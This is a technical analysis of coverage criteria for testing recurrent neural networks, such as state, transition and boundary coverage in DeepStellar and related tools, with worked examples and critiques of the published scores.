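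The measures also use only the final hidden state, which is one in 28 for MNIST and one in 124 for the speech commands. In *RNNRepair*, Xie and colleagues choose the number of clusters with a measure that covers every step. They pass each hidden state through the network's output layer, find the most common output in each cluster, and average its share over all clusters. Starting from one cluster, they add more until this average reaches a threshold. In one of their examples, the network classifies an image as an 8. At an early row, its hidden state is in a cluster where 35% of the states produce a 7 and 33% an 8. By the last row, which is the only one that purity takes into account, it is in a cluster where 98% produce an 8.

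Purity has no obvious meaning for a speech recogniser that produces transcripts, because a recording has no single label and nearly every transcript is different. One could adapt the stepwise measure by using the character the network ranks highest at each step as the label, but *DeepCover* includes no such test.

### Counting where sequences end

The coverage criteria in *DeepCover* follow the same interest in final states. Du and colleagues count the abstract states that a test passes through, whereas Golshanrad and Faghih count the ones in which it stops:

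- New final state coverage is the share of abstract states in which no training input ends but some test input does.
- Out-of-boundary final state coverage is the number of new abstract states, created by the radius rule, in which test inputs end. It is a count and not a percentage, because the number of possible new states has no fixed limit.
- Basic final state coverage is the share of the training data's final abstract states in which a test input also ends.
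- Basic label and final state coverage does the same for pairs of an abstract state and a predicted label.

Two further criteria weight the pairs. The first weights each pair by $W$, the number of training inputs that produced it. The second sums $1/(W+1)$ over all pairs the tests reach, so a pair that never occurred in training adds 1 and a pair that 99 training inputs produced adds 0.01.

Pairs of states and labels can reveal unusual inputs that states alone miss. In the film review example, every training review that ended in state 1 was positive. If a test review ends there but receives a negative label, state 1 is already covered, but the pair of state 1 and "negative" is new, and a tester would probably want to read that review.

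New final state coverage can be undefined or limited to two values on the clusters that Golshanrad and Faghih selected. Its denominator is the number of abstract states in which no training input ends. The Scale values imply that 24 of the 25 clusters for the MNIST LSTM contain final states, so the denominator is one and the score can only be 0% or 100%. On both speech networks, every cluster contains final states, so the denominator is zero and the score is undefined, although Golshanrad and Faghih's statistical test of the criteria lists a result for each network.

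## Counting visited states and boundary regions

Once the hidden states are grouped into abstract states, the simplest way to score a test suite is to count how many abstract states it visits. Du and colleagues first divide the abstract states into a major function region, which contains every state that the training data visited during profiling, and a corner-case region, which contains the rest. They argue that tests should cover the major function region extensively to check what the network has learned, and should also visit the corner-case region to find faults in behaviour that training never exercised.

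### Two regions

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues introduced the terms "major function region" and "corner-case region" in *DeepGauge* (2018), a set of coverage criteria for networks without loops. Three of them later worked on *DeepStellar*. *DeepGauge* records the smallest and largest output of each neuron on the training data. An input is in the major function region if every neuron's output stays within its recorded range, and in the corner-case region otherwise. *DeepGauge* uses only these two extremes because estimating the full distribution of every neuron's outputs would take too much computation.

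The grid rule defines the major function and corner-case regions differently from the range rule. Suppose that a neuron's training outputs all lie near 0 or near 1. Under Ma and colleagues' range rule, an output of 0.5 belongs to the major function region because it lies between the lowest and highest training outputs. Under Du and colleagues' grid rule, a cell that no training state occupies belongs to the corner-case region, even if visited cells surround it. In the worked example, the training data runs from 0 to 4 on both axes, so the range rule would put all 16 cells in the major function region. The grid rule puts only 6 there and the other 10 in the corner-case region.

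### Basic and weighted state coverage

Let $\hat{S}_M$ be the set of abstract states that the training data visited and $\hat{S}_T$ the set that the tests visit. Basic state coverage is

$$\text{BSCov} = \frac{|\hat{S}_T \cap \hat{S}_M|}{|\hat{S}_M|}.$$

Suppose that a test suite for the worked example has two inputs:

| Trace | Projected hidden states | Abstract states |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | (0, 0), (1.2, 0.5), (1.4, 1.3), (2.6, 1.1) | 00, 10, 11, 21 |
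| T2 | (0, 0), (1.5, 0.2), (2.4, 0.7), (2.9, 1.6) | 00, 10, 20, 21 |

The tests visit five cells, including four of the six that training visited, so BSCov is 4/6, or 67%. They miss the other two, cells 01 and 33.

BSCov scores tests by how many different cells they visit, so cell 33, which holds only the outlier at the end of trace D, counts as much as cell 10, which holds four training states. To reach 100%, a tester would need an input about as unusual as trace D. Rerunning the training data would always reach 100%, so a full score is possible in principle but does not require the tests to contain anything new.

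Weighted state coverage gives more credit for the states that training visited often:

$$\text{WSCov} = \frac{\sum_{\hat{s} \in \hat{S}_T \cap \hat{S}_M} w(\hat{s})}{\sum_{\hat{s} \in \hat{S}_M} w(\hat{s})}, \qquad w(\hat{s}) = \frac{\text{distinct training states in } \hat{s}}{\text{all distinct training states}}.$$

The training data in the example has 13 distinct hidden states.

| Cell | Distinct training states | Visited by the tests |
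|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | yes |
| 10 | 4 | yes |
| 11 | 3 | yes |
| 21 | 3 | yes |
| 01 | 1 | no |
| 33 | 1 | no |

WSCov is therefore 11/13, or 85%. All four training traces start at (0, 0), but the formula counts that point once. Counting every visit would give 14/16, or 88%. The choice could matter more for MNIST, where most images begin with several blank rows. The network's first few hidden states are then identical for thousands of images, so counting visits would count each of those states thousands of times instead of once.

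With the default weights, WSCov is the share of distinct training states that lie in cells the tests have visited. It rises quickly because a few ordinary inputs reach the most common cells. On DeepSpeech 0.1.1 with a (3, 10) grid, Du and colleagues found that 100 clips reached 67.9% of the cells visited in training but had a WSCov of 99.7%. The clips missed 191 of the 595 cells, which together held only 0.3% of the distinct training states. On average, a reached cell held roughly 150 times as many of these states as a missed cell.

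A score of 99.7% leaves almost no room for improvement. When Du and colleagues added 1,100 adversarial recordings, BSCov rose by 6.2 percentage points and WSCov by 0.2. WSCov is more useful for checking that a small test suite is representative, because a low score would mean that the suite omits much of what the network did on its training data. High scores are easy to get and give little information about unusual inputs.

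### Inverting the weights

Du and colleagues also report WSCov′, a version meant to favour rarely visited states. They obtain it by "inverting the original weights" but give no formula. This could mean replacing $w$ with $1/w$, which gives 49% in the worked example, or with $1 - w$, which gives 63%.

The published results fit the second reading, but with the number of abstract transitions as the denominator. The 100 speech clips covered 404 of the model's 595 states, so their inverted weights add up to $404 - 0.997 \approx 403$. The inverted weights of all 595 states add up to 594, which gives a WSCov′ of 67.8%. *DeepStellar* reports only 3.0%, as if the clips had missed nearly all the rare states. That figure is 403 divided by 13,643, the number of abstract transitions in the same model. The same calculation reproduces 24 of the paper's 25 WSCov′ values, so the low scores probably come from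 a mistake in the denominator.

Even with the right denominator, $1 - w$ gives rare states little extra weight. The average weight among 595 states is 0.0017, so nearly all the inverted weights are close to 1 and WSCov′ almost equals BSCov. The two scores therefore increase by similar proportions whichever states new samples reach. Du and colleagues saw such increases when they added adversarial samples, but this doesn't support their interpretation that such samples tend to reach rarely visited states.

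BSCov and WSCov together show that the adversarial recordings reached rare states. The original clips had already covered the common states, so any newly covered state had to be rare. Any other recordings that raised the coverage would also have reached rare states, whether or not they were adversarial.

A tester who wants to reward rare states could use $1/w$ or adapt the weight $1/(W+1)$ that Golshanrad and Faghih give to pairs of states and labels.

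### Coverage at the boundary

BSCov and WSCov ignore cell 20, which T2 visits but the training data never did. The third criterion, n-step state boundary coverage, counts such cells if they are close enough to the visited ones. The $i$-step boundary region $B_i$ contains the unvisited cells whose smallest grid distance to a visited cell is $i$, and

$$n\text{-SBCov} = \frac{|\hat{S}_T \cap (B_1 \cup \dots \cup B_n)|}{|B_1 \cup \dots \cup B_n|}.$$

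Du and colleagues had already defined this criterion in *DeepCruiser*, but they tested only basic state coverage there and first published boundary scores in *DeepStellar*.

The map below shows the distance of each unvisited cell in the worked example. Columns index the first axis and rows index the second.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 2 | 2 | 1 | visited |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
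| **1** | visited | visited | visited | 1 |
| **0** | visited | visited | 1 | 2 |

Seven cells are one step away and three are two steps away. The tests reach only cell 20, so 1-SBCov is 1/7 (14%) and 2-SBCov is 1/10 (10%). The same tests score lower on 2-SBCov because its region is larger.

The criterion gives credit for inputs that take the network somewhat outside the states it visited in training, but not for inputs that take it much further. A test state at (9.5, 9.5) would be twelve steps from cell 33 and would count toward neither score, although a tester would surely want to examine it.

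The boundary region also includes both cells outside the area that the training data occupies and holes within it. A hole may exist only because no training state happened to land there, and another batch of ordinary recordings might fill it. The formula gives the same credit for reaching either kind of cell, although reaching an outside cell is more likely to require an unusual input.

### How large is the region?

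The scores above count only cells within the 4 × 4 grid. If the axes continue beyond the training bounds, six more cells are one step away and another 13 are two steps away. The same tests then score 1/13 (8%) for 1-SBCov and 1/29 (3%) for 2-SBCov.

Du and colleagues do not say whether they counted cells beyond the bounds of the grid, but they must have, because they report a 3-SBCov of 0.4% for MNIST-LSTM with a (3, 5) grid. That grid has 125 cells, so if the denominator included only cells within it, reaching a single unvisited cell would give at least 0.8%. Going three steps outwards from a full 5 × 5 × 5 grid adds 638 cells, and 0.4% of a region of about that size is two or three cells.

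Outliers also enlarge the boundary region. A visited cell far from all the others adds 62 cells to the denominator in three dimensions and 376 in six, counting every cell within three steps of it. A few odd training recordings can therefore lower the boundary score of every test suite.

### Cells that no input can reach

Many cells beyond the bounds may be unreachable, because the entries of a GRU's state, like those of an LSTM's output vector, stay between −1 and 1. Suppose a tester uses one such entry as the only axis, its training values fill the range from −0.9 to 0.9, and $m = 10$. Each interval is then 0.18 wide. The first interval above the range runs from 0.90 to 1.08, so the network might still enter it, but the next one starts at 1.08 and is out of reach. The same holds below the range. At most two of the six cells within three steps are therefore reachable, so 3-SBCov cannot exceed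 33%. Twelve cells lie within six steps, so 6-SBCov cannot exceed 17%.

With several principal components, the limits still exist but are harder to work out. Some cells within the grid may also be unreachable, because PCA removes linear correlation between the axes but not other relationships. For example, if the second coordinate always stays close to the square of the first, the hidden states lie near a curve and much of the grid stays empty whatever the input.

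Ma and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem. Their neuron boundary coverage assigns each neuron two corner-case regions, one above its training maximum and one below its training minimum, so the total is fixed at twice the number of neurons. In LeNet-4, a small image classifier with 148 neurons, the 10,000 MNIST test images pushed about 20 neurons above their maximum but only about 7 below their minimum. They suggest that the ReLU activation function may be the reason. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron whose training minimum is zero cannot fall below it.

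Widening each neuron's range by half a standard deviation at both ends reduced the number of corner-case regions reached by the LeNet-4 test images from 27 to 2, so most of the outputs beyond the original range were only slightly beyond it.

In *DeepStellar*, no test suite had a boundary score above 2.0%, and the 100 original clips or images scored 0.0% at every setting that Du and colleagues list. They conclude that these states are "really hard to cover even by adversarial samples". Some of the states may be impossible to cover, but readers cannot tell from the scores which are impossible and which are only hard.

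The highest score, a 3-SBCov of 2.0%, came from a six-hour search for new test images on MNIST-LSTM with a (3, 10) grid. The boundary region of that grid has at most about 2,500 cells, so the tests covered at most about 50 of them. If all the covered cells were holes within the grid, counting only cells within the grid would have given a score of around 14% for the same tests.

Widening the region around the visited states from three steps to six probably added mostly cells that no test reached. Du and colleagues generated images for the two digit networks in three ways: guided by state coverage, guided by transition coverage, and at random. In all six cases, 3-SBCov was about 2.7 times 6-SBCov. If the images had reached many of the added cells, the two scores would have been closer together, and the ratio would probably have varied more.

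One remedy is to report the number, rather than the percentage, of boundary cells that the tests reached. Guo and colleagues note that percentages let testers set targets, such as 80% coverage, whereas counts are harder to interpret and to compare between models. For boundary states, however, an 80% target means little if nobody knows whether 80% of the cells are reachable. A count at least stays the same when someone adds cells that no test enters.

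Another remedy is to remove impossible cells from the total. Guo and colleagues describe Input Distribution Coverage, an input-space criterion that concentrates on feasible combinations of features. A tester could similarly drop the cells beyond the mathematical limits of the projection. The total would still include cells within those limits that no input produces, or that only meaningless noise produces.

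### What state coverage leaves out

T1 and T2 are different traces, but adding T2 to a suite that contains T1 doesn't increase BSCov or WSCov, because the only new cell T2 visits lies outside the major function region. Hidden states in the same cell can also differ in ways that matter. T1 ends at (2.6, 1.1) and T2 at (2.9, 1.6), both in cell 21. If the network were right about the first input and wrong about the second, adding the second input to the suite would expose the error without increasing either coverage measure.

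State coverage also ignores how often a test visits a state. A speech recogniser might spend one step in an abstract state on a clear recording and fifty on a noisy one. If both recordings visit the same set of states, they get the same score, although getting stuck in a state may be the fault a tester is looking for.

The order of the visits also doesn't affect the state scores. A trace that visits 00, 11, 10 and 21 has the same scores as T1, which visits 00, 10, 11 and 21, even though the network never moved from 00 to 11 or from 11 to 10 in the training data. Du and colleagues make the same point in *DeepCruiser*, noting that two inputs that cover the same states may still differ in their transitions.

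## Counting transitions and building the Markov chain

Transition coverage captures some of the order that state coverage ignores by recording which abstract state follows which. For each step in a training trace, the program looks up the abstract states of the hidden states before and after the step and records them as an ordered pair. Each distinct pair is an abstract transition. A transition can start and end in the same abstract state, because consecutive hidden states often fall in the same cell.

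In the worked example, the four training traces take three steps each. These 12 steps produce 8 distinct abstract transitions:

| Transition | Training steps | Traces | Share of all steps out of the first cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 → 10 | 3 | A, B, D | 3/4 |
| 00 → 01 | 1 | C | 1/4 |
| 10 → 11 | 2 | A, B | 1/2 |
| 10 → 10 | 1 | B | 1/4 |
| 10 → 21 | 1 | D | 1/4 |
| 01 → 11 | 1 | C | 1 |
| 11 → 21 | 2 | A, C | 1 |
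| 21 → 33 | 1 | D | 1 |

### From counts to probabilities

In *DeepStellar*, Du and colleagues use the shares in the last column as probabilities:

$$\Pr(\hat{s}, \hat{s}') = \frac{\text{steps from } \hat{s} \text{ to } \hat{s}'}{\text{all steps out of } \hat{s}}.$$

The abstract states and these probabilities together make up the discrete-time Markov chain.

The network is deterministic, so the same hidden state and input always lead to the same next state. The chain has probabilities only because it leaves out the input and treats all the hidden states in a cell as one. The network went from cell 10 to three different cells because the traces were at different points in the cell, received different inputs, or both.

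The definition of the chain requires the probabilities out of every state to add up to 1. Cell 33 does not meet this requirement because no training step leaves it. Neither does one of the four states in the small example chain in *DeepStellar*, which has no outgoing transition.

The chain also doesn't record where traces stop. Three training traces reach cell 21 and two of them end there, but the transition from 21 to 33 still has probability 1. Adding an "end" state would fix both problems. Cell 21 would then lead to 33 with probability 1/3 and to the end state with probability 2/3.

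### Basic transition coverage

Let $\hat{\delta}_M$ be the set of abstract transitions from training and $\hat{\delta}_T$ the set that the tests make. Basic transition coverage is

$$\text{BTCov} = \frac{|\hat{\delta}_T \cap \hat{\delta}_M|}{|\hat{\delta}_M|}.$$

Test trace T1 visits 00, 10, 11 and 21, which covers three of the training transitions. T2 visits 00, 10, 20 and 21. Its first transition repeats one from T1, and its other two never occurred in training. BTCov is therefore 3/8, or 37.5%, while the same tests have a BSCov of 67%.

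BTCov can distinguish between tests that state coverage can't. On the coarsest grid for MNIST-LSTM, the 10,000 adversarial images that added nothing to BSCov raised BTCov from 57.1% to 85.3%. The two recordings about science and literature also overlap slightly less in their transitions than in their states, sharing 64% of the transitions and 71% of the states found in either one.

However, BTCov does not count unfamiliar transitions. The reordered version of T1, which visits 00, 11, 10 and 21, has a lower BTCov than T1 itself (1/8 against 3/8), even though its transitions are less familiar. Du and colleagues defined a boundary criterion for new states but no equivalent for new transitions, and none of the six criteria from Golshanrad and Faghih counts transitions.

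A tester could separately count new transitions between states already seen in training. As with boundary states, a percentage of all possible pairs would be hard to interpret. The (3, 10) model of DeepSpeech 0.1.1 has 595 states and therefore 354,025 ordered pairs, of which training produced 13,643. Many of the others may be impossible because the two states are too far apart on the grid for the network to move between them in one step.

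Like state coverage, BTCov also misses a network that gets stuck in one cell, because only the first repeat covers a new transition.

### Weighted transition coverage

Weighted transition coverage adds up weights instead of counting transitions:

$$\text{WTCov} = \frac{\sum_{(\hat{s}, \hat{s}') \in \hat{\delta}_T \cap \hat{\delta}_M} w(\hat{s}, \hat{s}')}{\sum_{(\hat{s}, \hat{s}') \in \hat{\delta}_M} w(\hat{s}, \hat{s}')}.$$

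By default, the weight of a transition is its probability in the chain. The three covered transitions have probabilities 3/4, 1/2 and 1, which add up to 2.25. The probabilities of all eight transitions add up to 5, so WTCov is 2.25/5, or 45%.

The denominator is 5 because five cells have outgoing steps and each cell's outgoing probabilities add up to 1. WTCov is therefore the average share of outgoing probability that the tests cover across these cells. The shares are 3/4 for cell 00, 1/2 for cell 10, 1 for cell 11, and 0 for cells 01 and 21.

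These weights make every cell count equally, however rarely the network visits it. For example, only one training trace passes through cell 01, but a test that took the same step from 01 to 11 would raise WTCov by 20 percentage points. WSCov, by contrast, gives common states more weight.

The published scores cannot have come from these weights. An unvisited state adds nothing to the average, so WTCov can be no higher than the share of states with outgoing steps that the tests visit. On DeepSpeech 0.1.1 with a (6, 20) grid, 100 clips reached 1.7% of the 1,373,236 abstract states but had a WTCov of 5.1%. Both figures could be right only if around 900,000 of the states had no outgoing steps. A state lacks outgoing steps only if some recording ends there and none continues, so the 193,284 recordings in the profile could produce at most 193,284 such states.

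The scores make more sense if a transition's weight is its share of all recorded steps. In the worked example, the covered transitions account for 7 of the 12 training steps, which gives 58% instead of 45%. On this reading, WTCov, like WSCov, mostly rewards common behaviour. On DeepSpeech 0.1.1 with a (3, 10) grid, the original clips covered 23.5% of the transitions but had a WTCov of 95.5%, so the other 76.5% of transitions would account for only 4.5% of the training steps.

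Du and colleagues also report WTCov′, which inverts the weights as WSCov′ does. If $w$ is a transition's share of all steps, its inverted weight is $1 - w$, and the tests cover $c$ of $N$ transitions, then

$$\text{WTCov}' = \frac{c - \text{WTCov}}{N - 1}.$$

This formula reproduces 23 of the 25 values in *DeepStellar*, allowing for rounding. As with WSCov′, inverting the weights gives almost the same score as a plain count, here BTCov, which is $c/N$. The two scores differ by at most 0.9 percentage points in the paper, and on DeepSpeech 0.1.1 they are identical to one decimal place. WTCov′ therefore provides no separate evidence about rare transitions.

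### Does transition coverage include state coverage?

Du and colleagues write that basic transition coverage "subsumes" basic state coverage, meaning that tests that satisfy the first also satisfy the second. This is true at 100% coverage because every training trace takes at least one step, so every abstract state visited in training is at the start or end of some transition. Tests that cover all of these transitions therefore visit all of these states.

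Below 100%, neither score puts a useful limit on the other. Suppose a model has ten states and training produced all 100 possible transitions among them, including those from a state to itself. A single trace that visits each state once has a BSCov of 100% and a BTCov of 9%. Suppose the model also has 90 rare states, each entered once during training, from one of the original ten, and never left. Tests that make all 100 original transitions but never reach a rare state have a BTCov of 100/190, or 53%, and a BSCov of 10%.

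BTCov can also be higher than state coverage in the worked example. If the tests are the four training traces with the last step of trace D removed, they cover 7 of the 8 transitions (87.5%) and 5 of the 6 states (83%).

BTCov is lower than BSCov in all 25 results in *DeepStellar*, sometimes by a wide margin. Two six-hour searches on MNIST-LSTM, one guided by state coverage and the other by transition coverage, both produced test suites with a BSCov of 97.8%, so BSCov alone does not distinguish them. BTCov was 53.4% for the state-guided suite and 96.4% for the transition-guided suite.

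### The earlier model with inputs

For the Markov decision process in *DeepCruiser*, Du and colleagues grouped the inputs at each step into abstract inputs in the same way as the hidden states, and calculated a separate set of probabilities for each abstract input:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\hat{x}}(\hat{s}, \hat{s}') = \frac{\text{steps from } \hat{s} \text{ to } \hat{s}' \text{ on input } \hat{x}}{\text{all steps out of } \hat{s} \text{ on input } \hat{x}}.$$

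Markov decision processes usually describe a decision-maker who chooses an action in each state. Here, the abstract input replaces the action.

Suppose the inputs in the worked example fall into two groups, $u$ and $v$. From cell 10, both steps on $u$ led to cell 11, while one step on $v$ stayed in cell 10 and the other led to cell 21. The decision process gives the move to cell 11 a probability of 1 on input $u$, and each of the other two moves a probability of 1/2 on input $v$. The Markov chain combines the two inputs, giving the moves to cells 11, 10 and 21 probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and no longer shows that $u$ always led to cell 11.

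Two of the coverage criteria in *DeepCruiser* use these inputs. Input space coverage is

$$\text{ISCov} = \frac{\sum_{\hat{s} \in \hat{S}_T \cap \hat{S}_M} |\hat{X}_T(\hat{s})|}{\sum_{\hat{s} \in \hat{S}_M} |\hat{X}_M(\hat{s})|},$$

where $\hat{X}_M(\hat{s})$ and $\hat{X}_T(\hat{s})$ are the sets of abstract inputs that the network received in state $\hat{s}$ during training and testing.

Suppose training also used both kinds of input in cell 00, only $u$ in cells 01 and 11, and only $v$ in cell 21. With the two in cell 10, this makes seven combinations of state and input. If T1 contains only $u$, and T2 starts with $u$ and continues with $v$, the tests cover four of them: $u$ in cells 00, 10 and 11, and $v$ in cell 10. ISCov is therefore 4/7, or 57%.

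The formula can give scores above 100% because its numerator also counts inputs that the network never received in that state during training. Tests that tried both kinds of input in all six visited cells would score 12/7, or 171%. Counting only the inputs that occur in both sets would prevent this.

Weighted input coverage makes this correction and also depends on which states the tests reached next. For each combination of a state and an input that the tests share with training, it adds up the probabilities of the next states that the tests reached, then divides the total by the same denominator as ISCov. The combination of cell 10 and $v$ adds nothing, because T2 then moved to cell 20, and $v$ never led from cell 10 to cell 20 in training. The other three combinations add 1 each, so the score is 3/7, or 43%.

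The simpler model in *DeepStellar* omits inputs, so the tester doesn't have to choose settings for a second partition and has fewer combinations to cover. With 533 states and 100 abstract inputs, the decision process could have up to 53,300 combinations of state and input.

The chain cannot distinguish a normal response from a strange one if both make the same transition. For instance, a speech recogniser might usually move from one cell to another when the input is a vowel. If it made the same move during silence, a tester would want to know, but BTCov would count the transition as already covered. Du and colleagues tested only basic state coverage in *DeepCruiser*, so it is unknown whether the input criteria would catch such cases in practice.

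### Where the Markov chain goes wrong

In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current state, not on how the process got there. This is called the Markov property, and abstract states need not have it. In the worked example, the one trace that continued from cell 21 to cell 33 had reached 21 from cell 10, while both traces that reached 21 from cell 11 stopped there. The chain does not record this difference, so it allows the path from 11 through 21 to 33.

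Four traces are too few to establish a pattern, but the problem is general. Geiger and Temmel (2012), in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability*, study Markov chains whose states have been merged into groups. The merged process usually lacks the Markov property. It keeps the property for every starting distribution only if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each of the other groups.

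Geiger and Temmel also cite a proof that the chains that remain Markov after merging are "nowhere dense", even if the next merged state may depend on a fixed number of earlier ones. An arbitrarily small change to the probabilities can therefore make a chain lose this property. One of their examples merges two states that tend to repeat for different lengths of time. However long the merged state has lasted, an observer can't tell which of the two the chain is in, so no fixed number of earlier states is enough to recover the correct probabilities.

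These results concern chains with finitely many states, whereas a network's hidden states are vectors of real numbers. The Markov property can fail for a network even before its states are merged, because the next sound in a recording depends on what the speaker said earlier, and the hidden state may not preserve all of that.

The chain's transition probabilities depend only on the current state, so it allows paths that no training input produced. The path 00, 10, 10, 21 has a probability of $3/4 \times 1/4 \times 1/4$, or about 5%, although it appears in no training trace. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the model as a generalisation of the observed traces.

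Some of the extra paths might be possible with different inputs, but others may be impossible. Suppose that a network's hidden state is a counter that increases by 0.1 at every step, and that each cell is 1 wide. The network spends exactly ten steps in each cell. This gives nine repeats for every departure, so the chain's probability of staying is 0.9 and its probability of leaving is 0.1. The chain would leave a cell after exactly ten steps only 4% of the time, and it allows stays of one step or fifty, which no input could produce.

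The coverage scores do not depend on the Markov property. BTCov needs only the list of transitions. WTCov uses the probabilities one step at a time, as frequencies in the training data, and these are correct averages whether or not the property holds. The property matters for multiplying probabilities along a path, which no coverage criterion does. If the published weighted scores did use shares of all steps, none of the coverage results used the chain's probabilities.

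### Dependencies longer than one step

BTCov considers only two successive states at a time, which is the more serious limitation for testing. A longer history can matter because the abstraction loses some of the information in the hidden state. With the full hidden state, a longer history would in principle add nothing, since that state already contains everything the network has retained. For example, a network that processes film reviews may store a "not" from five words earlier in a direction that PCA discarded, or as a difference too small to change the cell. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) makes the same point about grids in general. If the partition is too coarse, beginnings of sequences that call for different treatment later end up in one state.

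Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, criticise *DeepStellar*'s chain for failing to capture dependencies over time. They also group hidden states with k-means, but one cluster can become several states in the final model if what follows it depends on how the network reached it. Their algorithm writes each training text as a sequence of clusters, arranges the sequences in a tree, and merges two nodes only if they have the same latest cluster and similar continuations.

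If history did not matter, each cluster would become a single state, and ten clusters would give 13 states, including one for the start and one for each of the two labels. The chain for a GRU that checks whether parentheses balance had exactly 13. The chain for a GRU that classifies IMDB film reviews had 1,505, which suggests that the current cluster leaves out a great deal of relevant history. However, Dong and colleagues suspect that their algorithm failed to find a compact model in this case, so some of the extra states may not reflect a real dependence on history.

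A tester could instead count sequences of three or more abstract states. The training data in the worked example contains eight distinct sequences of three, and T1 and T2 cover two of them, or 25%. Longer sequences record more history but soon become too numerous to cover.

Huang and colleagues deal with this in *testRNN* by describing each hidden state much more coarsely. Their sequence coverage sums the positive and negative entries of the LSTM's output vector separately at each step, then turns each series of sums into a pattern built from two or three distinct symbols. Their MNIST experiment used two symbols and looked only at steps 19 to 24. With one symbol per step, each series has $2^6 = 64$ possible patterns over these six steps, compared with about 268 million over all 28.

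## How the fineness of the partition changes the result

A coverage score depends on how finely the tester divides the space of hidden states. In the worked example, the tests T1 and T2 get different scores when each axis has two, four or eight intervals:

| Intervals per axis | Cells visited in training | Transitions in training | BSCov | BTCov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2/3 (67%) | 2/3 (67%) |
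| 4 | 6 | 8 | 4/6 (67%) | 3/8 (38%) |
| 8 | 12 | 11 | 5/12 (42%) | 2/11 (18%) |

With eight intervals per axis, the 13 distinct training states occupy 12 cells, so a test usually has to come close to a particular training state to cover a cell. If every distinct state had its own cell, the tests would share only the starting point with the training data, so BSCov would be 1/13 and BTCov would be zero. With one interval per axis, all states would fall in a single cell and both scores would be 100%.

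BTCov drops sooner than BSCov because a test must match a training step at both ends to cover a transition.

A finer grid also separates states that a coarser one merges. With four intervals, T1 and T2 both end in cell 21. With eight, they end in different cells, and T2 covers a state that T1 misses.

### Thirteen grids

For *DeepStellar*, Du and colleagues built 13 grids for each of their four networks. The table shows the number of abstract states and transitions that training produced in the older speech recogniser and in the GRU that classifies digits.

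| $(k, m)$ | Possible cells | DeepSpeech 0.1.1: states | Transitions | MNIST-GRU: states | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 25 | 26 | 187 | 28 | 192 |
| (2, 10) | 100 | 88 | 1,067 | 92 | 1,203 |
| (2, 20) | 400 | 325 | 8,185 | 334 | 8,740 |
| (2, 40) | 1,600 | 1,221 | 74,936 | 1,241 | 57,506 |
| (2, 80) | 6,400 | 4,700 | 733,007 | 4,656 | 167,640 |
| (3, 5) | 125 | 107 | 1,416 | 109 | 1,188 |
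| (3, 10) | 1,000 | 595 | 13,643 | 606 | 9,973 |
| (3, 20) | 8,000 | 3,811 | 179,925 | 3,713 | 72,989 |
| (3, 40) | 64,000 | 26,154 | 2,480,927 | 22,829 | 183,478 |
| (3, 80) | 512,000 | 183,724 | 18,408,782 | 101,417 | 218,765 |
| (6, 10) | 1 million | 65,550 | 2,567,944 | 34,423 | 139,595 |
| (6, 20) | 64 million | 1,373,236 | 23,057,145 | 149,801 | 209,887 |
| (6, 40) | 4.1 billion | 15,804,002 | 38,324,511 | 215,680 | 223,505 |

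The number of abstract states for the speech recogniser increases about 600,000-fold from the coarsest grid to the finest. The share of possible cells visited during training falls from 60% at (3, 10) to 0.4% at (6, 40).

As the partition gets finer, the number of transitions per state first rises and then falls. On the speech recogniser it is 7 at (2, 5), 156 at (2, 80) and 2.4 at (6, 40). At first, finer cells distinguish more of the states the network can move to from each state. Eventually, the network enters most cells so rarely during training that only one or two transitions out of each are recorded.

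Du and colleagues scored 100 correctly transcribed clips and 100 correctly classified images on three grids each:

| Network | $(k, m)$ | Abstract states | BSCov | WSCov | BTCov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | (3, 10) | 595 | 67.9% | 99.7% | 23.5% |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | (6, 10) | 65,550 | 13.7% | 81.1% | 0.8% |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | (6, 20) | 1,373,236 | 1.7% | 22.9% | 0.1% |
| MNIST-LSTM | (2, 5) | 28 | 85.7% | 100.0% | 57.1% |
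| MNIST-LSTM | (3, 5) | 109 | 71.6% | 99.4% | 32.1% |
| MNIST-LSTM | (3, 10) | 632 | 54.6% | 96.4% | 15.1% |

The clips cover two-thirds of the speech recogniser's abstract states on one grid but less than a fiftieth on a finer one. WSCov falls more slowly than this share because ordinary clips mostly reach cells that contain many distinct training states. At (6, 20), the cells they reached held about 13 times as many distinct training states as the average cell.

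### A limit set by the length of the tests

Part of this fall is unavoidable. The network has one hidden state at a time, so a test suite with $N$ time steps in total can visit at most $N$ abstract states and make at most $N$ transitions, ignoring the starting state that all traces share. Therefore

$$\text{BSCov} \le \frac{N}{|\hat{S}_M|}, \qquad \text{BTCov} \le \frac{N}{|\hat{\delta}_M|}.$$

These limits exceed 100% on a coarse grid and have no effect, but on a fine grid they can determine most of the score. At (6, 20), a BSCov of 1.7% is about 23,300 of the 1,373,236 abstract states, or 233 per clip.

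Du and colleagues do not report the length of their clips, but it can be roughly estimated from the average in Common Voice. According to Mozilla, the first release contained nearly 400,000 recordings totalling 500 hours, or about 4.5 seconds per recording. One DeepSpeech step covers 20 milliseconds, so an average clip has about 225 steps. Mozilla's *Streaming RNNs in TensorFlow* (2018) equates 16 steps with 320 milliseconds for the unidirectional version. The bidirectional version has the same step length because it computes sound features every 10 milliseconds but keeps only every second one, as a user worked out in *MFCC feature dimensions*, a thread on Mozilla's forum.

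That is slightly fewer than the 233 states per clip that the score implies. Even if rounding could lower the figure to 227, the test clips must have been at least a little longer than average. With only 227 steps per clip, every step would need to land in a different cell that training had visited. The clips were probably longer than that, because some steps must have landed in cells that the tests had already covered or that training had never visited. With seven-second clips, two steps in three would still have covered a new state.

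At this granularity, BSCov largely measures how much audio the suite contains. Reaching 80% would take at least 1.1 million steps, or six hours of speech, whichever recordings the tester chose. At (6, 40), it would take at least 70 hours. A tester could also raise the score by slowing the recordings, since the network would then take more steps to process the same words.

The limit on transitions takes effect on coarser grids. At (6, 10), 100 clips of average length could cover at most 0.9% of the transitions, and the actual score was 0.8%. For the digit networks, 100 images have 2,800 steps, which already limits BTCov on MNIST-LSTM to 45% at (3, 10).

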